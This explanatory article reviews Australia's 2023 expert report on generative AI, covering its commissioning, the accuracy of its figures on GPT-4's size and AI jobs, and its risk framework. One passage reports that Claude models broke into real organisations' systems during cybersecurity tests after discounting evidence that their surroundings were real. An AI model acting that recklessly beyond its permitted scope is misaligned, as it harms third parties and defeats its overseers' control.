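# Australia's 2023 Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI

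## How the report was commissioned, written and released

*Generative AI: Language models and multimodal foundation models* is a short expert report that Australia's National Science and Technology Council commissioned in February 2023. The Council advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science and technology. Professors Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq led the writing. The report is dated 24 March 2023, and the government published it on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper on regulation, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*.

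Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most AI in everyday use before 2022 did narrower tasks with existing material, such as labelling emails as spam or ranking films on a streaming service.

A large language model (LLM) is a kind of generative AI that writes text. Engineers split a huge body of text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model estimates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. To write, the model picks a probable piece, adds it to the text, and calculates again. This process doesn't check sentences against the facts, so an LLM can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

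"Multimodal foundation model" (MFM) is the report's term for a large general-purpose model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. A user might give one a photograph and ask a written question about it. It is called a "foundation" model because, after one expensive round of training, many other companies can adapt it to their own products.

Large language models had existed for several years before most people heard of them. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public use one for free through a chat window to request an essay, a contract clause or working code. Governments that had treated AI as a matter for specialists suddenly had to answer questions about it from schools, employers and journalists. In a 2024 speech, Ed Husic, then science minister, said the report was commissioned because of "some pretty big step-change developments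 involving generative AI".

### The request

The Prime Minister, then as now Anthony Albanese, chairs the Council. In early 2023 Husic was deputy chair and the Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, was executive officer. Brookes, in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, a news story from March 2023, listed six expert members besides the head of CSIRO, the national science agency, and noted that the group met only three or four times a year. One of the six was Bell, an anthropologist who had worked for the chipmaker Intel and was by then directing the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University.

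Husic made his request in February and disclosed it at the National Press Club in Canberra on Wednesday 22 March (National Press Club of Australia, *Believing in science and acting on science*, 2023). When Paul Karp of *The Guardian* asked what the government was doing about harmful uses of AI, Husic replied that he had "quietly, about a month ago" asked the Council to look at how the technology had reached this point, how it would evolve, what it implied and "how Governments should respond" (*Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address, ABC News*). Some accounts date the commission to March, probably because the public learned of it then, but Husic's reply and the Chief Scientist's notice of the report both point to February.

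He made it fairly clear at the Press Club that he expected some sort of rules. Brookes quoted him warning businesses that if they failed to get their own frameworks right, the public would expect the government to step in, as it had after the data breaches at the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. But he also said that voters might one day ask governments why they had not used AI.

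The written brief was narrower than the minister's description of it. Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) had two questions to answer. The first was "What are the opportunities and risks of applying large language models" and MFMs over the next two, five and ten years. The two-year mark passed in March 2025, and the other two fall in March 2028 and March 2033. The second question sought examples of strategies that "other advanced economies" had adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT. Neither question covered what Australia should do, although Husic's description had included "how Governments should respond". Few governments had put anything in place by the date on the text, which was less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

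The question about opportunities and risks also contains a wording error. It concerns "applying" LLMs and MFMs "learning technologies", a phrase with a word missing or a word too many. Digital Policy Alert's *Published National Science and Technology Council Report on Generative AI* inserted "in", which turns the whole inquiry into one about educational software. The report's brief was much wider, and "learning" almost certainly refers to machine learning.

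### Five weeks of writing

The Council asked the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which the country's national academies jointly advise government, to prepare the report. ACOLA brought in the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), the Academy of the Humanities and the Academy of Science. The lead authors were Bell from the Australian National University, Burgess from Queensland University of Technology, Thomas from RMIT University in Melbourne and Sadiq from the University of Queensland. Another 24 experts contributed material, and seven peer reviewers read the report.

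The Council commissioned the work and relied on ACOLA to find people who knew the subject, so the Council's own lack of AI expertise matters less than it seems to. A reader who commented under Brookes's story thought the whole exercise misconceived because the Council's expert members included an astronomer, a plastic surgeon and a specialist in insect genomics, and only the mathematician had a field anywhere near AI. That description of the Council is roughly fair.

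The schedule is a better reason for concern. If Husic made his request about a month before 22 March, the authors had roughly five weeks to recruit contributors, gather evidence, draft the report, send it to reviewers and revise it. At the Press Club, Husic still described the checking as yet to come, saying that colleagues would test the work and "it will be peer reviewed as well". The report is dated two days later. He was probably describing the process loosely, with the review already under way. Even so, seven reviewers working at that pace could judge whether an argument was balanced and whether something important was missing, but they could hardly trace every number to its origin, and some of the report's figures fail that check.

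That risk was arguably worth accepting, because ministers were already fielding questions about ChatGPT in March and a careful study delivered a year later would have been out of date. A rapid response information report is meant for such situations. Experts quickly write a short, peer-reviewed summary of the available evidence so that a government doesn't have to rely on press coverage.

Although the report was written quickly, its public release was slow. The text is dated 24 March, and Bell presented the findings to the Council in Canberra five days later. Australia's Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council 15th meeting* (2023) records that she covered recent developments, business models, ethical questions and the difficulty of finding out what data the companies had used. The members then discussed productivity, jobs, misinformation and regulation. The Prime Minister's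 advisers therefore had the material within weeks of the request, as intended, but the public did not get the report until 1 June, almost ten weeks after the date on the text. Digital Policy Alert gives 24 March as the publication date, which places the report's entry into public debate two months too early.

### Whose report it was

On the day of release, accounts differed on whose report it was. Husic called it the Council's paper in *Safe and responsible AI*. The opposition Coalition attributed it to the Chief Scientist in *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023), a statement welcoming both documents. ACOLA's statement, which appears in ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), called it an "independent report" that the academies had developed. The published text carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the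 views of the government or the Chief Scientist. ACOLA's description is therefore the most accurate. The opposition's is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because the Chief Scientist's office released the report on its own website.

The description of the report as "independent" needs some qualification, because Bell sat on the Council that commissioned the work, led the work, and then presented it to the Council. This is not unusual in a country with relatively few senior AI scholars, and nothing in the public record suggests that a minister shaped the findings. But the Council could not judge the report with detachment, so that job fell to the academies and the seven reviewers.

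Burgess and Thomas were both directors of the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. *Generative AI*, the centre's own announcement (Dela Cruz, 2023), lists nine more of its researchers among the report's 24 contributors and seven reviewers. Several of them are law professors, whose knowledge was useful for a report that had to deal with regulation. But colleagues in one centre tend to agree on which problems are important. A report from this group was likely to be stronger on the social and legal effects of AI than on where the engineering was heading, and the ten-year question depended heavily on the engineering.

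Another limit of the format is that reports of this type typically make no recommendations. The rule is meant to let experts establish what is known and leave ministers, who answer to voters, to decide what to do about it. It also protects the experts from having the government reject their recommendations. The drawback is that readers have to work out what follows from the evidence, and the choice of foreign examples can influence them without anyone having to defend it. Brookes's headline in March had promised an "AI plan", but the document released in June was a briefing.

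ACOLA's press statement of 1 June was less restrained than the report. It called for political leadership and more input from the academies' own fellows. Richard Holden, who chaired ACOLA's board, said Australia "must engage proactively and passionately with this technology". The statement also predicted that emerging technologies, including AI, "will create more jobs than any lost". Economists disagree about that forecast, and ACOLA offered no evidence for it. Because the report could not make recommendations, advice of this sort appeared only in a format without peer review, where it was bound to be weaker.

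### The discussion paper

Husic released the two documents together. He intended the report to provide "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward" and the discussion paper to set out what the government might do. HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), a law firm's briefing from that month, describes the discussion paper as building on the report. In the centre's announcement, Burgess called it "incredibly gratifying" that the work had informed the consultation. Some influence is plausible, since the department had the report for two months before it published. It is harder to trace a particular policy option to Bell and colleagues, who made no recommendations.

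The report, on generative AI, also had a narrower subject than the discussion paper, which covered AI of every kind. *Responsible AI Australia* (2023), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' notice inviting responses, gives streaming recommendations and bushfire prediction as its first examples. It mentions ChatGPT as evidence that the technology was growing more powerful and more popular. The report could therefore supply background but little direct evidence on much of what the department wanted to know.

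The department's stated aim, which Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) quotes, was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape" and possible ways of filling them. It asked the public 20 questions, which reflected concern about trust as much as about harm. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) notes that the government regarded AI as a critical technology for the national interest but saw that Australian businesses were adopting it slowly. Husic later called low trust "a handbrake" on uptake. On this view, regulation was partly a way to increase AI use, whereas critics usually argue that regulation slows adoption.

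MinterEllison's *An AI balancing act* (2023) reports that the department offered a draft risk management approach along with an overview of existing rules in Australia and abroad. Under such an approach, an organisation's duties grow with the harm that a particular use of AI could do, so a tool for sorting job applicants attracts more scrutiny than one for sorting holiday photographs. Mondaq's *Calculated risk* (2023) notes that the European Union favoured the same principle. Where an AI system had a lasting effect on people, as in hiring or staff evaluation, the department considered frequent internal monitoring and training for the staff responsible (National Law Review, 2023). It also drew on a separate review of the Privacy Act, which had proposed that businesses disclose when they use personal information in automated decisions and explain those decisions to consumers who ask.

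The department left open whether any of this would be compulsory. Its notice invited views on voluntary tools and principles, laws and mandatory standards, or both. Australia already had voluntary AI ethics principles from 2019, which the government had tested with companies including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank. Husic also pointed to $41 million in the latest budget for responsible AI. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* gave the figure as $101.2 million, which was the total for a wider package that included quantum technology.

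The consultation opened on 1 June and was due to close on 26 July, but the department extended it to 4 August. It received more than 500 submissions. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, lists members of the public, digital rights groups, universities, industry bodies, law firms, health and care organisations and government agencies among the participants. Participants disagreed with one another, and when HSF Kramer (2023) reviewed the AI industry's responses in November 2023, it found that even these differed on how the government should regulate the technology.

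## What the report said generative AI could do, and whether its figures hold up

Before weighing the risks of generative AI, Bell and colleagues had to explain it to ministers who knew it mainly as ChatGPT. Their short, mostly sound explanation is that the models predict from patterns in their training data and that the main novelty by 2023 was scale.

OpenAI's research on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, supports the point about scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described a system with nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many parameters. The researchers trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, to see what size alone changed. In one test, the models had to predict the last word of a passage. Adding a few worked examples to the request made the smallest model almost 20% worse but improved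 the largest by 10%, to 86.4% accuracy. The previous record was 68%, and the largest model beat it without being retrained for the task.

Size didn't help on every task. On one set of factual questions, the largest model got 29.9% right even with examples to follow, while an earlier system that could look up documents got 44.5%.

Bell and colleagues also explained that ChatGPT processes a user's request before passing it to the model, and processes the model's answer before showing it to the user. A person who asks for something dangerous may therefore get a refusal that the model alone would not have produced. Two companies can also sell products that run on the same model but behave quite differently. A government that tests only the model would therefore learn only part of how a product behaves.

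### Six stages in the life of a model

The report divides the development of a model into six stages and attaches a way of reducing risk to each. In outline, they work like this:

| Stage | What happens | How the developer can reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text from a very large collection | Choose and clean the data |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples or human ratings | Reward answers that people judge helpful and safe |
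| Filtering | Software screens requests and answers | Block harmful material |
| Pre-release testing | Staff and outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour | Fix faults before the public finds them |
| Release | Customers get access | Limit who can use the model, and for what |
| Monitoring | The developer watches how people use it | Correct faults and cut off misuse |

Mistakes at the first stage are the hardest to repair. For GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed web text, collected between 2016 and 2019, and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of it. The 45 terabytes sometimes given as the size of the training set is the figure before filtering. The researchers selected pages for quality, not safety, by comparing them with well-written reference texts. They also tried to remove text that overlapped with their planned tests, because having test questions in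 the training data inflates a model's scores. A bug left some of that text in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they kept the model and estimated how much the overlap had distorted the scores.

Outsiders usually can't inspect this stage. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Bell and colleagues cite, OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4 to predict the next piece of text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. It withheld the model's size, the computing power used and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety, but promised to share more with selected third parties. The six stages are therefore more useful for identifying where a developer can act than where a government can check that it has.

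The scheme also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, but some companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A user who runs such a model on their own machine can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it.

### Where a government could act

Bell and colleagues also described the technology as a stack of layers that depend on one another. Chips and data centres are at the bottom, models run on them, and companies build applications on top of the models. They argued that regulation could apply at several points in the stack.

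This division into layers is right, and useful, because people often talk about regulating "AI" as if it were one thing. But the Australian government has far more authority over an Australian hospital or bank that uses a model than over the company that trained it. The report attributes most of the resources for generative AI to "a small number of large multinational and primarily US-based technology companies". Jones quoted that passage on the day of release in *New government report reveals fears that Australia will fall behind on AI*. The report names Google and Microsoft. One company can also operate in several layers. Microsoft, for example, supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 and also sells its own applications.

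The government is also a large customer. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney and one of the report's seven reviewers, made this point in June 2023 in *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?* He argued that the rules a government sets for its own purchases can become de facto rules for other industries. This approach needs no new law and works even when the supplier is overseas.

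### The hundred trillion parameters

The report's worst figure is in its main text, which states that GPT-4 "will be trained on 100 trillion parameters". A footnote correctly gives the model's size as unknown.

The sentence also wrongly describes a model as trained "on" parameters. Developers train models on data. Its future tense was already out of date, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten days before the date on the report.

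Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts about the figure of 100 trillion parameters, which is 571 times GPT-3's 175 billion. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a common format, the model would fill 200 terabytes. The best chips in wide use for this work held 80 gigabytes each, so just storing the model would take 2,500 of them. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) ran 3,072 such chips together at what they believed was a record speed for a model with a trillion parameters. At that speed, training a model of 100 trillion parameters on as much text as GPT-3 processed would have taken more than 11 years.

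The number came from Andrew Feldman, the head of the computer-chip company Cerebras, whom Will Knight of WIRED interviewed in August 2021 for *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. Feldman said that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready "for several years". He had an obvious interest in the idea that models were about to become enormous, because Cerebras was promoting hardware that could run a model with 120 trillion connections. He admitted that no such model existed.

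A newsletter writer then turned the remark into a headline. He later apologised for this in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, which describes what followed. His article drew 100,000 readers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the article's figure at an online meeting soon afterwards, and the writer published a correction in April 2022, but few people noticed it. After ChatGPT came out, pictures of a tiny GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 spread across social media, and two of them got about five million views on Twitter.

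Altman again denied the claim about 100 trillion parameters in January 2023, calling it "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. Fortune (2023) places the interview at an event in San Francisco, where he also complained about the "GPT-4 rumor mill". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the picture on 20 January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. All of this was public before Husic asked for the report.

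OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's true size. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives an unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make the report's number about 55 times too high. Later models were probably smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor, had around 200 billion parameters and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models of that time would have had close to 10 trillion. Epoch's analyst did not expect the shrinkage to last.

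The mistake matters mainly because of the picture of progress it gave ministers. Developers found that they could get more from a smaller model by training it on more text. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). It is about one fifty-eighth the size of GPT-3 and was trained on about 37 times as many tokens. The paper also lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. So a parameter count on its own is now a poor measure of either cost or ability.

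### Three hundred years on one chip

The report's other memorable figure holds up much better. Bell and colleagues wrote that training GPT-3 on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most developers use for AI, would take "over 300 years".

Anyone can check this with a standard rule of thumb. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Two of the six come from calculating a prediction, and four from working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens:

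6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives almost the same total, 3.14 × 10²³ operations, in its table of models. A V100, the type of chip OpenAI used, might perform about 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second on this kind of work. At that rate, one chip would need about 10 billion seconds, or roughly 330 years.

The answer depends on the assumed speed. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li assumed 28 trillion operations a second and got 355 years. Narayanan and colleagues, whose paper the report cites, gave "approximately 288 years", which implies about 35 trillion operations a second. The report's "over 300" therefore contradicts its own source. But the error is small, and smaller than the uncertainty in the true figure, so a reader who remembered "about three centuries" would not have been misled.

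The figure of three centuries exaggerates how hard GPT-3 was to copy, because nobody trains such a model on one chip. At the speed that Narayanan and colleagues reached with 3,072 newer chips, the calculation for GPT-3 would take about a week. Li calculated that one training run would cost US$4.6 million at the cheapest cloud rates in 2020. That leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts, and it assumes that the chips never sit idle. Even so, a large university or a mid-sized company could find that much money. The real obstacles were getting thousands of chips to work together and hiring people who knew how to do it.

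### How weak was Australia?

In one of the report's most quoted judgements, Bell and colleagues said Australia had skills in computer vision, robotics and the social and governance side of AI, but called its "core fundamental capacity" in LLMs and related areas "relatively weak".

The report's source for that statement, reference 34, does not support it. The paper never mentions Australia or compares countries. *A No-Code Low-Code Paradigm for Authoring Business Automations Using Natural Language* (2022), by Desmond, Duesterwald and two colleagues at IBM in the United States, describes a way for office workers to automate routine tasks without programming. A user writes a business rule in ordinary English, a language model translates it into a stricter form of English that the user can check, and conventional software turns that into code. On a small set of loan rules, the best model produced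 an exact match 99% of the time, and 98% after training on only 100 examples.

The most likely explanation is a numbering error, as the paper would fit a sentence about people writing software in plain English. Either way, the report contains no evidence for the claim, which newspapers and founders immediately took up.

The claim was still probably true. CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence foundation models*, published in March 2024, draws on a German count of 125 foundation models, of which 73% came from the United States and 15% from China. That leaves about 15 models for all other countries combined. Elanor Huntington, a CSIRO director, said that such models "are rarely made in Australia" and that local industry was becoming more dependent on them. This is much better evidence than an IBM paper, but a count of finished models measures skill only indirectly, because a country could have many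 capable researchers who publish their work or move overseas without releasing a model.

Some Australian founders disagreed with the report's pessimism. Aiden Roberts, who ran a company that makes medical training simulations, told Jones that models like OpenAI's were great feats but not especially complicated to build. He thought almost every advanced country could compete, and cited the United Arab Emirates' quick entry into the field. Li's price estimate gives him some support. But Roberts was describing what Australia could do if it spent the money, which doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues' account of what it had. He also conceded that Australian universities had been slow to teach deep learning, the technique behind these models, and that each major one needed its own cluster of GPUs.

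Walsh thought the biggest risk was that Australia would miss the opportunity by spending too little. He noted that Britain had just announced £1 billion for AI on top of several billion already committed, and wrote of the Australian government that "We've not seen any such ambition". He argued that the internet, GPS and wifi came from publicly funded basic research, not venture capital.

Husic's launch statement was not a reply to Walsh, but it was the closest thing to an official answer. In it, the minister said the government had "made a good start" with its $41 million investment. Britain's extra billion pounds was worth about A$1.9 billion, more than 40 times as much, for a population about two and a half times as large. The Australian money was also for industry, so it did little to address Walsh's complaint about fundamental research. Walsh's historical argument is less convincing when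 applied to generative AI. Private companies paid for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a government that funds basic science can't be sure that a leading model will result. Walsh is also a university researcher, and so belongs to the group that would receive the money.

By December 2026 the gap at the top had not closed. The strongest public models come from three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and the best models that anyone can download come from China. Smaller models are more attainable than the report implied. Training SmolLM3 took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, some 40% fewer than GPT-3. At Li's 2020 prices, training SmolLM3 would cost less than US$3 million. An Australian group could afford a small model for a specialised purpose, and Samantha Lengyel, another founder whom Jones interviewed, had called in 2023 for investment in a "sovereign" model under national control. Neither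 Lengyel nor the report settled whether building such a model would be worth more than adapting a foreign one.

### "Not intelligent"

Bell and colleagues also told ministers that the models "are not intelligent". As a remark about how the models work, this was a reasonable warning to people who assumed that a fluent program must understand them.

Even in 2020, though, "patterns" covered more than copying. Li looked at GPT-3's arithmetic results and noted that the model added two-digit numbers perfectly but got fewer than 10% of five-digit sums right. There are 10 billion possible five-digit sums, and Li estimated that for a model to memorise a tenth of them, about 1% of its training data would have had to be such sums, which is very unlikely. Li concluded that the network had, to some degree, learned to work with numbers. The argument is rough, because some sums might be easier for a model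 for other reasons, but it shows how prediction can produce a skill that nobody put in the data directly.

Since then, developers have also started training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and letting them work through many intermediate steps before answering. "Predicts the next word" still describes how models produce text, but it no longer covers everything that shapes that text.

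The statement is out of date as a description of what AI can do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, less of the idea came from the agents, but they still worked out the proof.

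*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports a less famous result from a cleaner test. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, so the model could not have found the answers in its training data. It got 49 right. Several of its answers had looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions. All 50 problems were well defined and had a final answer to check, unlike much of the work that people call intelligent.

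A person can accept both results and still deny that the models are intelligent, if the word means understanding or awareness, which neither experiment measured. But a minister planning for the next ten years would naturally have read "not intelligent" as a limit on what the systems could do, and no such limit lasted even four years.

Judgement has improved less evenly than calculation. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Bell and colleagues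 had listed testing as a stage at which developers find and fix such faults, but in these cases the damage happened during the tests.

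## How the report weighed opportunities and risks

The brief covered opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years. Bell and colleagues called forecasting opportunities over a decade "almost impossible" and described areas where they expected generative AI to have an effect, rather than organising their answer by time period.

That was honest, and it probably kept some bad predictions out of the report. The report's one firm statement about an upcoming model, that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, was badly wrong.

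The choice also had drawbacks. A list of areas doesn't help a minister distinguish a risk that is two years away and needs money in the next budget from one that is ten years away and may only need monitoring. It also left no forecast to compare with events when the two-year mark passed in March 2025. The report could have given ranges, or named the developments that would make a risk more urgent. It does not discuss AI agents acting on their own, but by March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were already offering agents that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, such as clicking and typing their way through websites.

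### What "exposed" means

On work, the report offered a number: 19% of US jobs have at least half of their tasks exposed to LLMs. It came from a paper that had appeared the same month. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time a person needed, with no loss of quality. If ChatGPT or a similar tool could do that by itself, the task was directly exposed. If it would take extra software built on top of the model, the task counted for half:

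exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed only with extra software

For example, an occupation might have 20 tasks. ChatGPT alone could halve the time for five of them, extra software could do the same for another 12, and neither would help with the last three. The first five tasks add 25% to the score, and the next 12 add 30% because they count half, for a total of 55%. Everyone in that occupation is therefore counted in the 19%, even though ChatGPT alone speeds up only a quarter of the tasks.

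The result depends heavily on the half weight. Based on human ratings, 3% of workers were above the halfway mark when the researchers counted only what existing models could do with language and code, and 49% were above it when they gave full weight to tasks that needed extra software. A minister who read only the 19% figure could not have known that much of it depended on products nobody had built yet.

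The ratings are fairly rough. The human raters were researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked. They knew the models well but mostly didn't know the jobs, and barbers were rated as having reasonably high exposure. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its labels for whether ChatGPT alone would help matched the human ones 80.8% of the time. But the humans and GPT-4 each said it would help with only about 15% of tasks, and two raters guessing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was a weak 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that needed extra software were also counted.

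Jobs can also be exposed to AI without being lost. Eloundou and colleagues' definition of exposure included both tasks where AI helps a worker and tasks where it replaces one, and they made no prediction about timing. If a solicitor spends half the week drafting and software halves the drafting time, the firm gains a quarter of the solicitor's week. It might then employ fewer solicitors, or cut its prices and take on more clients.

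The paper's most useful finding for a government was arguably that no workers in jobs needing the least preparation were above the halfway mark for exposure, compared with 34.5% of workers in jobs at the second-highest level, which usually require considerable training. Retraining schemes designed for factory closures would miss most of these exposed workers.

### The 161,000 specialists

Bell and colleagues also gave evidence that AI would create work, including a forecast that 161,000 AI specialists would be needed "globally" by 2030. That number is implausibly small for the whole world, because the Technology Council of Australia, an industry body, counted 33,000 AI workers in Australia alone in 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Could Have 200,000 AI Tech Workers by 2030*.

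The figure almost certainly comes from a CSIRO forecast for Australia. Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than four million Australian job advertisements placed since 2014 and found 5,200 closely related to AI. They combined these with other data and estimated that the country had 6,600 AI specialists, up from 650 in 2014. They forecast that Australian industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030. They attributed the wide range to uncertainty about scientific progress and how quickly companies would adopt AI.

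The CSIRO report's own list of quick facts omits the lower number, giving only "up to 161,000". It also calls these workers "new", although the chapter behind it describes the size of the whole workforce. A news story from the time dropped "up to" from its headline, *Australia needs 161,000 AI specialists by 2030*. Bell and colleagues' report, which is about generative AI, gives the figure as a single global number. The original estimate was a cautious range for Australia alone, and it covered robotics and computer vision as well as language.

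To reach the top of the range, the 2019 workforce would have had to grow 24-fold. The Technology Council of Australia later made a higher forecast, of up to 200,000 jobs by 2030, but the two forecasts can't be compared directly because the Council also counted non-technical jobs tied to building and growing AI systems, such as marketing and sales.

Even with the country corrected, the figure is weak evidence that new jobs will make up for lost ones. Australia had about 14 million workers in 2023, so 161,000 specialists would be just over 1% of them. A clerk whose job disappears is also unlikely to become a machine learning engineer. Any large gain in jobs would have to come from the rest of the economy, as cheaper services led people to buy more of them, and a count of AI specialists doesn't measure that gain.

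### Three classes of risk

The report sorted risks into technical risks, contextual and social risks, and systemic social and economic risks. Technical risks come from the system itself, which may produce something false or biased. Contextual and social risks depend on where people use it. An invented fact could do far more harm in advice about a prescription than in a birthday speech. Systemic risks build up across a whole society or economy. Bell and colleagues warned of one such risk, the concentration of the technology in a few, mostly American, companies.

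The report's risk classes help in deciding who should act. A developer can reduce errors in a model, but only a hospital can decide whether its doctors may rely on it, and neither can do much about market concentration. But the classes don't rank risks by likelihood or severity, so a minister still had to decide which to address first.

The report explained that the models predict from patterns. This was good evidence for the risk of inaccuracy, because nothing in that process checks the facts. It was also good evidence for the risk of bias. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 388 occupations and found that it was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Filtering offensive language out of the training data wouldn't fix that, because the pattern can come from sentences that are each inoffensive.

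The concern about misinformation was that a machine can write a thousand different versions of a lie for almost nothing, so the labour of writing no longer limits how many a liar can spread. That concern has held up, but much of the damage has been more personal. In July 2026 Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who had contributed to the 2023 report, wrote *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), which listed problems Australians already faced, including voice cloning, more convincing scams, apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and chatbots that had isolated teenagers. Most of these problems hurt particular people, and a government watching mainly for false news at election time would miss them.

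Privacy problems in AI predate chatbots. Hajkowicz and colleagues describe a project by Google's DeepMind and London's Royal Free Hospital to detect kidney injuries. The hard part was protecting 1.6 million detailed patient records, and the British privacy regulator raised concerns about whether patients knew how their data was being used. Consent is even harder to obtain for generative AI because developers collect text from the open web, written by people they have no dealings with.

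First Nations data raises a different issue, because privacy law mostly protects individuals. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control how others collect and use data about their communities, lands and cultures. A developer could satisfy a privacy rule by removing every name from a collection of traditional stories, yet still take stories the community never agreed to share. Removing the stories from a model after training is also very difficult.

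On energy, the report's own figure of 300 years on a single chip allows a rough estimate. The chips OpenAI used for GPT-3 draw up to 300 watts each:

300 years × 8,766 hours × 0.3 kilowatts ≈ 790,000 kilowatt-hours

That is about as much electricity as 140 Australian homes use in a year. The true amount was higher, since the servers' other parts and cooling also use electricity, but it is still small for a national economy. Electricity use after that first training run is the bigger concern, because developers keep training new models and every answer to a user takes more electricity.

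### The argument over extreme risks

The report treated the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation mainly as a public concern that might polarise debate. It gave ministers no way to judge whether the concern was justified, although they were bound to be asked. On 30 May 2023, two days before the report became public, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

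Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian policy group, read the government's papers and feared that officials were disregarding catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. In its response to the discussion paper, the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group in Sydney, made the fullest Australian case for taking such risks seriously. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) separated the risks of using AI for a particular purpose from those that arise while a company is developing a model. A fraud detection system can wrongly block a customer's card but can't give dangerous dietary advice, whereas a general model can do things its developer never planned.

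The institute argued that models gain abilities as developers train them with more computing power, and that some of these abilities could be dangerous. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear. Tests can't prove that a dangerous one is absent, because nobody can try every possible request. The institute concluded that some users will eventually find abilities that the developer missed, and that rules about particular uses come too late to prevent this. It wanted developers to show that their most capable models were safe before release, as drug companies must with medicines, and countries to agree on common standards.

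The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug trial measures known outcomes in patients with a particular illness, whereas McCalman and colleagues argued that tests can't reveal every dangerous ability of an AI model. If they are right, no developer can fully prove that a model is safe, and a strict version of their rule would ban the most capable models. They said they did not want a general ban, so the rule would have to define an acceptable level of risk, which they left to future standards.

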